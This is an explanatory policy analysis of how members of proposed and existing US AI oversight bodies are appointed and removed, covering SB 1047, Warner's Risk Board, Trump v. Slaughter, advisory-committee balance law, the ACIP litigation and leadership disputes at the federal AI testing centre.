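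Under the U.S. Senate text, five officials would each select "one or more" members of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board (the bill has "one of more", one of several slips in the draft). They are the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of the Treasury, and the directors of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend government and industry networks. The Secretary of Commerce would then add people from outside the federal government, choosing from:

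- leading technical experts with no affiliation to an AI developer or provider
- leading technical experts who do have such an affiliation
- people who know how to develop tests for AI models
- people with any other knowledge that the Secretary thinks would further the board's work

The bill joins these four descriptions with "and". Read literally, that would require each outsider to be both affiliated and unaffiliated with an AI company, so the four must be separate categories. The bill does not clearly require the Secretary to appoint someone from every category, and it sets no number for any of them. A Secretary could appoint one independent expert and six people from AI companies, and it would be hard to show from this clause that the appointments broke the law.

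Warner's bill also does not fix the size of the whole board. SB 1047 assigned one seat to weapons experts and two to academics, while Warner's bill leaves that sort of decision to the five officials, any of whom could add members. This can help when the technology changes quickly, because a Secretary who suddenly needs an expert in AI-designed viruses can appoint one without going back to Congress. But an official who expects to lose a vote can also appoint more voting members to change the result.

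The board has no civil-rights category, and as in California, the omission follows from the board's job. It would determine which capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety, and write best practices for developers on matters such as cybersecurity and staff with access to models. A biased hiring system doesn't fit very well under either task. Two of the four outside categories also require "technical" experts, which would exclude most lawyers and many social scientists. Catastrophic-risk researchers also have no category, but many of them build tests for dangerous capabilities and would qualify on that basis.

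The catch-all category could let in a civil-rights lawyer, a virologist or a political ally of the Secretary. The bill would somewhat limit the Secretary's discretion by placing the board under the general law on federal advisory committees, which requires balanced points of view.

Members would serve for up to three years and could have one further term. They would write the procedure for filling vacancies, which would have to include a vote when a term ends. When a member leaves early, the chair would nominate a replacement, from the same category "to the extent practicable", and a majority of the board would have to approve the nominee. Since the members also elect the chair, the first appointees would have much influence over who came next. The NSA's director, for instance, would have no formal say over who succeeds the NSA's original pick.

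This could protect the board from a new administration that wanted to replace every member as terms expired. It could also let one school of thought keep its majority indefinitely, which ought to worry anyone who thinks AI safety researchers already agree with each other too readily.

The Secretary would keep one strong power over membership. Members would lose their seats if they were refused the required Top Secret clearance or if the Secretary determined that they "should be restricted" from classified information. The bill sets no criteria of its own for that determination and provides no appeal, so a Secretary might use it to remove a troublesome member, including one chosen by the Treasury or the NSA.

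A board that studies threats from hostile states needs to read intelligence about them, as supporters of the clearance rule can argue, but it isn't obvious that every member does. The bill already allows closed sessions, and Warner could have let uncleared members miss the classified ones. The rule would also exclude many of the foreign researchers who work on AI in the United States, whatever their expertise, because the US government almost never clears non-citizens.

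### Warner's AI Safety Board and Cruz's objection

Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would create the AI Safety Board that Cruz blocked in September. It would also require developers to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for imminent threats to national security, according to Roll Call. Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible".

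Neither Roll Call nor Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported who would sit on the board, and the senators Roll Call quoted argued about its powers. Membership matters more here than in July's bill because this board would write enforceable standards rather than give advice. Officials who get poor advice can look elsewhere, but companies would have to follow the standards even if the board had overlooked something.

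Cruz's complaint about the board's authority is partly about who would make the decisions. He would prefer "independent judges". Roll Call didn't report exactly what he meant, but he probably meant that a court should decide when the government may restrict a model. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI firms and a government power to restrict models, which would require someone to rule on which models are unsafe.

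Federal judges would be more independent than most boards because they hold office for life and no AI company pays them. But they would bring no AI expertise. A judge might hear one AI case among hundreds of others and would learn the technical facts mainly from witnesses hired by the two sides. Under the federal rules of evidence, the judge also decides who is qualified to testify as an expert, so a generalist would decide in every case who counts as an AI safety expert.

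Courts also rule only on disputes that someone brings to them, whereas Warner wanted a body that could write testing standards before anything went wrong. The two could be combined, with a board that sets standards and a judge who must agree before the government blocks a release. Cruz's objection would then be a reason to limit the board's powers, but the board would still need members.

Cruz also said that Congress shouldn't legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He said he was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing, Belmore reported. Both of Warner's bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

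### Who controls a majority

A board acts by voting, so the number of votes each kind of expert holds matters, though arguments about boards tend to focus on labels such as "AI safety expert".

The clause that creates SB 1047's board has no voting rule. If a proposal needs a majority of all nine members, the governor's five appointees could pass it without any of the legislature's four. The state Senate could refuse to confirm one of the governor's picks, but it couldn't substitute its own candidate. Members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so a governor could replace an appointee who didn't agree with the others. The drafters used the privacy agency's language on independence but not its method of dividing appointments, which gives the governor only two of the five board seats.

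Warner's Risk Board has no fixed size, but it could plausibly have one member for each of the five officials and one for each of the four outside categories, which also makes nine. The Secretary of Commerce would then pick a majority, five of the nine members, made up of one of the first five and all four outsiders. The director of NIST also works for the Secretary, so a count of six is probably more realistic.

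Now add a tenth seat for a civil-rights expert.

| Board | Members | Votes needed | Members picked by the governor or Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| With a civil-rights seat that the governor fills | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| With a civil-rights seat that the Speaker fills | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Warner's Risk Board, one member per official and category | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| With a civil-rights seat that the Secretary fills | 10 | 6 | 6 |
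| With a civil-rights seat that another department fills | 10 | 6 | 5 |

If the governor or the Secretary fills the new civil-rights seat, control of the board does not change. If someone else fills it, the governor's appointees drop to exactly half the board and need at least one outside vote to pass anything. The Secretary's appointees would formally need one too, though the NIST director's appointee would probably provide it. Who fills the seat therefore affects control of the board more than its civil-rights designation does.

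The split is closer when members are counted by expertise. SB 1047's board would have had three specialists in catastrophes (the weapons, infrastructure and AI safety experts) and four people from AI development and research (industry, open source and the two academics). If each group voted together, neither would have the five votes needed for a majority, so the Senate Rules Committee's two appointees, who needed no qualifications, would decide every contested question. The developers and academics would need one of them, and the catastrophe specialists would need both. Real members would not vote so uniformly. Many AI academics worry about catastrophe, and if the Speaker chose two of them, that side would have five votes.

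A tenth member changes this in a way that campaigners for extra seats may not expect. The number of votes needed rises from five to six. If the civil-rights expert supports a regulation, her vote only makes up for the higher threshold, and if she opposes it, the regulation needs one more supporter than it did before. She could therefore help to stop a rule, but she could never save one that the original nine would have rejected. For a board whose main power was to approve regulations, that makes an added seat a slightly deregulatory change, whoever fills it. (She might still persuade the others, and arithmetic can't capture that.)

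Civil-rights groups would have done better to ask for an existing seat, which would have kept the voting threshold at five. If the Rules Committee had to give one of its two seats to a civil-rights expert, and that expert sided with the catastrophe specialists, each side would have four votes and the last unrestricted member would decide.

The catch-all category in Warner's bill would let the Secretary appoint a civil-rights expert to the board without any change to the bill, but the Secretary could then appoint three more company engineers. A guaranteed seat gives a group much less influence when the number of other seats isn't fixed, so a group that wants to influence a federal board should probably ask for a maximum board size before it asks for a seat.

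### Designs with no board

Some members of Congress have proposed oversight bodies with no board seats to divide. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an under secretary. The U.S. Senate text gives this as the bill's purpose. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, describes the bill as "a starting point for discussion".

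The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill. It would require developers of advanced systems to submit information before deploying them, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office.

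This bill covers a broader range of harms than SB 1047 or Warner's Risk Board, but it doesn't ensure expertise in all of them. Its opening clause lists civil liberties and healthy labour markets alongside national security. The Energy Department's best-known technical staff are the scientists at its national laboratories, some of whom design nuclear weapons. They are well placed to judge whether a model could help someone build a bomb, but they have no special knowledge of wrongful arrests or lost jobs. Because the programme has no board, legislators can't reserve a seat for someone who does. Hawley has since stressed security, and in September 2026 he argued in the Washington Post for mandatory testing before release on national-security grounds, as Roll Call reported.

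Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a cabinet department. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles in October 2026 that would give the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies partly on independent evaluators.

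With a single head instead of a board, everyone knows whom to blame. Senators can question one nominee closely instead of approving nine with little scrutiny, and one person can make a decision in an afternoon. Expertise comes from the staff instead, whom the head hires without a public argument about categories of expert.

An office run by one under secretary risks adopting that person's view of AI. An under secretary who thinks extinction is a fantasy, or that nothing else matters, can reorganise the staff to match, and the next president's appointee can reverse the changes. A board with designated seats at least forces people who disagree to meet, and a member who loses a vote can publish a dissent.

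The better design depends on what the body does. Testing a model is mostly technical work, and a competent director with good engineers can probably do it without a nine-member board supervising. The case for a mixed board is much stronger when the body decides how much risk the public should bear. Hardly any of these proposals separates the two jobs, although SB 1047's final version came fairly close by having officials draft the rules and a board approve them.

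### California after the veto

After vetoing a board with designated seats, Newsom convened a panel he chose himself, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. None of the three was a catastrophic-risk researcher or civil-rights advocate by profession. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that summer.

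Two of these leaders could have filled the academic seats on the board Newsom had just rejected, but he could pick them without the Speaker choosing them or the Senate confirming anyone. This makes an informal panel quick to set up, but it also makes it easier for a governor to choose people whose views he already likes. The group's conclusions can still be sound, and Wiener, whose bill Newsom had vetoed, took up its recommendations.

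The group published its final report in June 2025, and SB 53 was meant to put it into law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 creates no board for frontier models and instead divides the work among existing bodies. Developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires, and whistleblowers report to the Attorney General. The Department of Technology reviews each year whether the law still covers the right models and companies.

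The Assembly committee had wanted a board in 2024 because an unelected office was going to decide which companies the law covered and who could audit them. The final version of SB 53 includes neither power. Legislators removed provisions from an earlier draft that required independent audits from 2030 and let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can adopt it. This leaves the decision to legislators, whom voters can remove, but when changes in technology make the definition outdated, it stays outdated until they pass a new law.

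SB 53 did keep the consortium that would plan CalCompute. SB 1047 had listed the eligible groups without saying how many members each would get, but SB 53 sets the numbers. Four members come from universities and national laboratories, four are technology experts, three come from labour organisations, and three come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The Secretary of Government Operations, a member of the governor's cabinet, appoints the first two groups. Those eight appointees are a bare majority of the fourteen members, so they can outvote the labour and public-interest members on every question, even though those members have guaranteed seats. The consortium, like its predecessor, depends on the legislature for funding.

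In September 2026, the same month he signed the laws on private auditors, Newsom named four advisers on AI. They include Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who has long argued that governments should license private regulators, and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in the Biden White House. The Blueprint is largely about discrimination, privacy and the right to an explanation, and neither SB 1047's board nor Warner's Risk Board had a seat designated for those subjects. Nelson is an adviser because Newsom chose her, and after he leaves office in January 2027, his successor can choose different advisers or none.

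## Who appoints and removes members: the US legal rules

Newsom can choose or dismiss informal advisers as he likes. A president has less freedom in filling a federal board, because the Constitution limits who may appoint the board's members. But since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, a president can probably dismiss the members of almost any federal board that regulates companies.

### How someone reaches a federal board

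How board members are appointed depends on how much power the board has. The Constitution's Appointments Clause applies to "officers", which the Supreme Court takes to mean people who hold a continuing post and exercise significant authority under federal law. A board member who writes binding rules for AI companies would be an officer, and one who only gives advice usually wouldn't.

Principal officers answer only to the president. The president nominates a candidate, a Senate committee normally holds a hearing, and the full Senate votes. If a simple majority confirms the candidate, the president makes the appointment. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, are appointed this way.

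Inferior officers work under someone the Senate has confirmed. Congress can require Senate confirmation for them too, or it can give the appointment to the president alone, a court or the head of a department, but to nobody else. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976) the Supreme Court struck down the original design of the Federal Election Commission, in which congressional leaders chose four of the six voting members. Congress therefore couldn't copy the provision in SB 1047 that let the Speaker of the California Assembly fill two seats. Warner's July bill avoids the problem because its Risk Board only advises. If Congress gave that board binding powers, companies could challenge the members picked by the directors of NIST, the NSA and CISA, none of whom heads a department.

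A board's independence also affects who must appoint its members. The Preventive Services Task Force makes recommendations that determine which preventive care insurers must cover. In Kennedy v. Braidwood (2025), the Supreme Court held that the health secretary could appoint the panel's members without Senate confirmation, because he could dismiss them at will and block their recommendations. If Congress wanted an AI board whose members the Commerce Secretary could neither dismiss nor overrule, they would probably need Senate confirmation. Senators would then have a say over each member, but could also leave seats empty for months.

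Advisory committees are much simpler to fill. A department head or other official appoints the members, usually after ethics checks, and the Senate has no role.

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 allows someone to do a Senate-confirmed official's job temporarily after that official leaves. The deputy takes over by default, but the president can instead choose an official whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee of the same agency. The usual limit is 210 days, with extensions while a nomination is pending. The act doesn't cover seats on independent commissions, which stay empty until the Senate confirms someone. An AI office with a single head could therefore be run for most of a year by someone the Senate hadn't confirmed for that job.

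### How Trump v. Slaughter changed dismissal

Unless a law provides otherwise, whoever has the power to appoint an official can also dismiss that official. For most of the past century, Congress limited this power for commissions. The FTC's statute, for example, allows the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a typical for-cause standard. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in Humphrey's Executor (1935) because it considered the FTC's work partly legislative and partly judicial, and so not really executive.

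In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democrats on the five-member FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. In letters quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, he called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities" and gave none of the statutory reasons for removal. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled Humphrey's Executor.

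In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Roberts (2026) reasoned that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it for him. An agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three activities that the Court counted as executive power: regulating private conduct, deciding cases inside the agency, and suing on behalf of the United States.

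The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The same would apply to an AI commission that set binding standards for developers, even if its statute restricted removal.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for its governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court ruled narrowly that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. A new AI commission would have no such history. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in Slaughter, asked why agencies that influence monetary policy should be the only ones exempt. She also pointed out that the Constitution doesn't mention removal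 and that its drafters didn't debate it.

Supporters of the ruling argue that voters can hold a president responsible for an agency only if he controls it. In a concurrence quoted in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch attacked the case for independent experts more directly, writing that the idea of technical experts neutrally charting the nation's path soon looked "quaint". That is a reasonable objection to letting a board of AI researchers decide how much risk the public should accept, but it is less persuasive for a board that has to report whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because a member who expects to be sacked for an unwelcome finding may soften it.

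Congress has ways to avoid at-will removal, but each has a drawback. Roberts accepted that Congress can create independent bodies to assist it with its own work. An AI panel that reported only to Congress could therefore probably keep its members' protections against removal, but it couldn't regulate anyone. Federal judges, whom Cruz prefers to a board, still hold office for life. State legislatures can also protect members of their own AI boards, because the ruling is about the president's powers, not governors' powers.

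The Court left open whether a president can directly dismiss an inferior officer whom a department head appointed. This could matter for a board inside the Commerce Department, though perhaps not much in practice, since the president can dismiss a Commerce Secretary who refuses to dismiss a board member.

### What party caps and fixed terms still achieve

A party cap limits how many members of a board may belong to one political party. At the FTC, no more than three of the five commissioners can come from the same party (Smith, 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*). Slaughter held one of the seats that this cap left for Democrats.

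The cap stops a president from appointing a fourth Republican or a fourth Democrat, but it does not require him to keep the minority members or replace them after he dismisses them. The FTC kept operating without any Democrats because its rules base a quorum (the number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid) on the commissioners in office rather than all five seats. Trump has also dismissed Democratic members of other agencies, including ones that protect people from job discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). One of those agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, would handle complaints about biased hiring software.

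Courts have said little about what a party cap requires. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to decide whether the Federal Election Commission's cap unlawfully restricted the president, because nobody could show that he would have chosen differently without it. In Myers v. United States (1926), a decision that otherwise favoured presidential power, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can set reasonable qualifications for an office if they leave the president a real choice. That supports party caps and designated seats for AI experts. But a president could now argue that if he must control the executive branch, Congress can't tell him which party to hire from. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that argument.

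A president can also follow the rule without respecting its purpose, by choosing an independent or a member of the other party who agrees with him. This seems to happen less than it used to. In a 2018 article, *Partisan Balance with Bite*, law professors Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel estimated appointees' politics from their campaign donations. They found that as the parties drew apart, seats for the other party increasingly went to people whose politics really differed from the president's.

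Party doesn't reliably predict a person's views on AI, though. Hawley, a Republican, wrote his testing bill with a Democrat, while Cruz, also a Republican, blocked Warner's board. A president could obey a party cap and still appoint three Republicans and two Democrats who all hold the same view of AI risk.

Fixed terms have also lost most of their protective effect. A commissioner with a seven-year term could once outlast a president who disliked her, but after Slaughter the president can remove her before it ends. Staggered terms, which expire in different years, still have some use, because even a president who dismisses nobody must regularly send the Senate new nominees. Some statutes weaken this effect by letting members stay on after their terms until a successor arrives.

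The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could rely on voting rules instead, by requiring a quorum or a supermajority. How well this would work depends on whether the law counts seats or serving members. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, three held by the president's party and two by the other:

| Rule for passing a standard | All five members serving | After the president dismisses both minority members |
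|---|---|---|
| Majority of members in office | The president's three can pass it alone | Two of the remaining three can pass it |
| Quorum of four members, then a majority vote | The president's three can pass it if one minority member attends | The commission cannot act |
| Four votes, however many seats are empty | At least one minority member must agree | The commission cannot act |

The last two rules protect AI companies from a one-party commission much better than they protect the public from a commission that cannot act. Under either rule, a president who wants the commission to regulate has a reason to keep at least one minority member, but a president who wants no regulation can dismiss both minority members and leave it unable to do anything. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox that January left it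 with two members, one short of its quorum.

### Fair balance on advisory committees

Congress sets different rules for panels that only give advice. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced", both in its members' opinions and in relation to its work. Agencies must also guard against improper influence by special interests or the appointing official. The act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees.

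Judges usually assess fair balance against the committee's job, and have not held that every interest is entitled to a seat. In 1983 the appeals court in Washington accepted that anti-hunger groups could sue over President Reagan's commission on government waste, which consisted largely of business executives, but the groups lost because the commission's purpose was to apply business methods to government. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a Trump commission on policing broke the act because its members all came from law enforcement. By that reasoning, a panel that designs tests for dangerous AI capabilities could probably consist entirely of technical people, but a panel on police use of face recognition would be hard to defend if it had no civil-rights expert.

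Winning such a case may not change much. The policing commission was eventually allowed to publish its report with a disclaimer about the violation. But in 2019 a Montana court barred the Interior Department from using advice from an unlawful committee on mineral royalties. Some judges doubt that courts should hear these cases at all. In a 1989 case, one appeals judge thought the act gave courts no usable standard for measuring balance.

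The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, took a broader view in Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler (2020), letting scientists challenge an Environmental Protection Agency policy that barred holders of the agency's grants from its advisory committees. An order excluding everyone with effective altruist funding from AI panels might face a similar challenge, although the government would have a better argument if it tied the exclusion to a specific financial conflict of interest.

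### The vaccine committee as a test

The hardest recent test of fair balance involves the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends who should get which vaccines. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides whether to adopt its recommendations, and federal law ties insurance coverage to them.

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing opponent of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He said replacing them all would restore public trust. He named the first replacements two days later and added others in the following months. The new committee made COVID vaccination an individual decision and voted 8 to 3 to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers test negative. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without involving the new committee.

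The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. They argued that most of the new members lacked relevant expertise and shared Kennedy's views, and that he had skipped the normal selection process. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Boston decided they would probably win. The ruling, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), relied heavily on ACIP's charter, which Kennedy had signed and which requires members to have knowledge of vaccines or immunisation.

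Murphy could find no vaccine expertise in six of the fifteen members, including a psychiatrist and an emergency physician. Three more had some experience but too little, such as a management professor with two recent papers on COVID vaccines. That left six with meaningful experience, apparently including two late appointees whom he assumed to be qualified because they had joined after the groups filed their motion. He concluded that non-experts could not represent the range of opinion within an expert community, so he did not have to decide how many vaccine sceptics would be too many.

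Murphy also criticised the selection process, which had usually taken about two years and included open nominations and review by a steering committee. Kennedy's took less than four months, even on a generous reading. Murphy suspended thirteen appointments and every vote the new committee had taken, and he separately blocked the January cut. He did not restore the 17 dismissed members or choose new ones, because he considered it the agency's job to strike a lawful balance.

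The administration had told Murphy that the new members all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. On appeal, it has focused on whether courts can review appointments at all. The Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) argues that the committee's membership does not injure the medical groups, because the committee's recommendations have no effect until the CDC's director adopts them. For the same reason, the department says, an appointment is not the kind of final decision that courts can review. The department also accuses Murphy of "judicial credentialing" without a legal standard, and of suspending even members he had not found unqualified.

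The most convincing part of this defence is the objection to the remedy. Murphy explained that the whole selection process was tainted, which is a reason to distrust all thirteen appointments, but blocking them left the committee with too few members to act. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that at the appeal hearing on 6 October, the First Circuit's chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. By then, ACIP had not met since March. The court does not seem to have ruled on the appeal yet. The administration did not appeal against the suspension of the votes or of the January cut, so those suspensions will stand for now even if Kennedy gets his appointees back.

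The challengers have the better argument on the substance, since it is hard to call a vaccine committee balanced for its work when most of its members don't work on vaccines. But the case also shows that the act does little to protect sitting members. The medical groups' victory did not return any of the 17 to their seats. The CDC's director can also still reject whatever a lawful committee recommends, a power that passed in February 2026 to an acting director, Jayanta Bhattacharya, who already ran the National Institutes of Health.

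The argument about final decisions could matter even more for AI. If the First Circuit accepts it, opponents of a one-sided AI panel would have to wait to sue until an agency acted on the panel's advice. ACIP's advice affects insurance coverage, so there is usually a later decision to challenge. But an AI panel might persuade a Secretary not to regulate, and opponents would then find it much harder to identify a decision to challenge.

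A judge would also have fewer written standards to apply to an AI board than to ACIP, which had a charter that named the relevant kinds of expertise and a written plan for balancing its membership. Federal regulations stopped requiring such plans on 16 December 2025. If an AI board's charter asked only for "AI safety experts", a court would have little basis for calling anyone unqualified. A Congress that wants an enforceable balance should therefore write the kinds of expertise into the law.

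The fair-balance requirement may not apply to a board with binding powers. Before ruling, Murphy (2026) asked both sides about a footnote in Braidwood, where the Supreme Court said that the Preventive Services Task Force "ceased to be an advisory committee" once Congress made its recommendations binding. Both sides agreed that FACA still covers ACIP, and the medical groups pointed out that ACIP's recommendations take effect only when the CDC's director adopts them. FACA might likewise cover an AI board whose standards took effect only when the Commerce Secretary adopted them. If a board could impose standards by itself, as Warner seems to have intended in September, the fair-balance requirement would probably not apply, and its members would probably have no protection from dismissal.

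## Appointments to the US federal AI testing centre and the White House task force

Hardly any of these rules apply to the federal office that already tests frontier models. The Commerce Department created it within NIST in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST has about 3,400 people and works mostly on measurement and technical standards. The office has no board, and the Senate doesn't confirm its director. No statute requires the director to have particular expertise or protects the director from dismissal.

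In VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*, Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said that NIST's staff are ordinary federal employees, so its work is "not at the whims of whoever is in power". That description fit the staff better than the top job. The AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came straight from the White House in February 2024, after helping to drive Biden's executive order on AI.

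### The dispute over Paul Christiano in 2024

In December 2023, before the institute had a director, Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST to raise concerns about a planned research partnership with RAND, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. VentureBeat reported that they complained that findings in AI safety research "are often self-referential".

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists had threatened to resign because the institute was about to hire Paul Christiano. Staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano is a catastrophic-risk researcher who used to run OpenAI's work on aligning language models and helped to pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback,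 which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

The story relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", all anonymous. It did not make clear whether they worked at NIST, or how many people had threatened to leave. One source alleged that NIST had rushed the hiring without telling anyone until that day. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who had reportedly ordered the appointment herself, had not replied to VentureBeat when it published, and neither had Kelly or Christiano. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the headline in a thread called *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*. One saw nothing in the article to support it, while another thought a threat to resign was concrete enough to count as a revolt.

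Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in April. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano Head of AI Safety, to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, welcomed the new team in the same announcement, the closest NIST came to a public reply. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by NewsBlur, the department does not comment on staffing, and the publication could not find any NIST employee who had publicly talked of leaving.

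At least two people told a reporter that some staff were angry enough to threaten resignation, but that isn't enough evidence to call it a "revolt". There were no public resignations, though civil servants who leave over an appointment don't usually announce it, so some may have left.

Christiano's critics objected mainly to his beliefs about the future. On a 2023 podcast, he had put the chance of a deadly AI takeover at 10–20%, and the overall chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at up to 50%. He has also called such numbers guesses and advised people not to defer to them. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Ars Technica that the underlying problem was Biden's executive order, under which "NIST has been directed to worry about these fantasy scenarios". Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists cited the same order in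 Christiano's defence. It told NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik considered him "extremely qualified" to do so.

Bender and Kaushik therefore agreed on why Christiano got the job. Once the president had told NIST to look for weapons risks, a specialist in testing models for dangerous capabilities was an obvious hire. Anyone who wanted the institute to concentrate on bias or privacy had already lost the more important argument over the institute's purpose. Kaushik had some sympathy for NIST's scientists, who were used to measuring things that exist and now had to help evaluate "hypothetical risks". He told VentureBeat he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

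Christiano was one of seven leaders, and the only one known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, was to handle relations with civil-society groups, and Mark Latonero, who had advised the UN's human-rights office, was to lead international work. But Christiano was in charge of the tests, so he probably had more influence over the institute's findings than the others.

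### The directors since 2025

Kelly announced her departure in early February 2025, two weeks after Trump returned to office. Locascio had already left NIST. Later that month, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration would soon dismiss as many as 500 NIST employees on probation, which usually lasts a year. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, warned that this could be fatal for the institute, because most of its staff were new enough to be on probation.

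In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, gave the institute a new purpose and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". It became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to use his preferred term for AI.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the centre. Burns, a machine-learning researcher, had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. He was out after four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*, and there are two accounts of what happened.

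According to MeriTalk's summary, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal fight with the company over military use of its models. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published the Commerce Department's version in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). According to that article, the department had selected someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

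These accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. The Daily Signal's story originally said he would leave the centre, and an editor's note records the change. The accounts don't conflict on the reason, because the department didn't give one. The Post's explanation is probably right, since it fits the timing and nobody has offered another. Later articles that repeat it are weak confirmation, because they may be relying on the Post. The Commerce officials who picked Burns almost certainly knew his last employer, which was on his LinkedIn profile, so if the Post is right, the White House probably overruled them.

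A potential conflict of interest was a legitimate reason to hesitate over Burns, but the department did not mention one in its statement. A director who has just left Anthropic might still own its shares while judging its models and those of its competitors. A government could make him sell the shares and stay out of Anthropic's tests, or it could decide that a director who has to avoid one of the most important developers isn't much use. The reported objections to Burns and, two years earlier, to Christiano were about the people they had been associated with, not their ability to do the work.

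The department chose Chris Fall as the replacement. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. MeriTalk listed other senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office, none of them specifically in AI. Fall knew how to run government science, and he had no recent job at an AI company that might have drawn objections.

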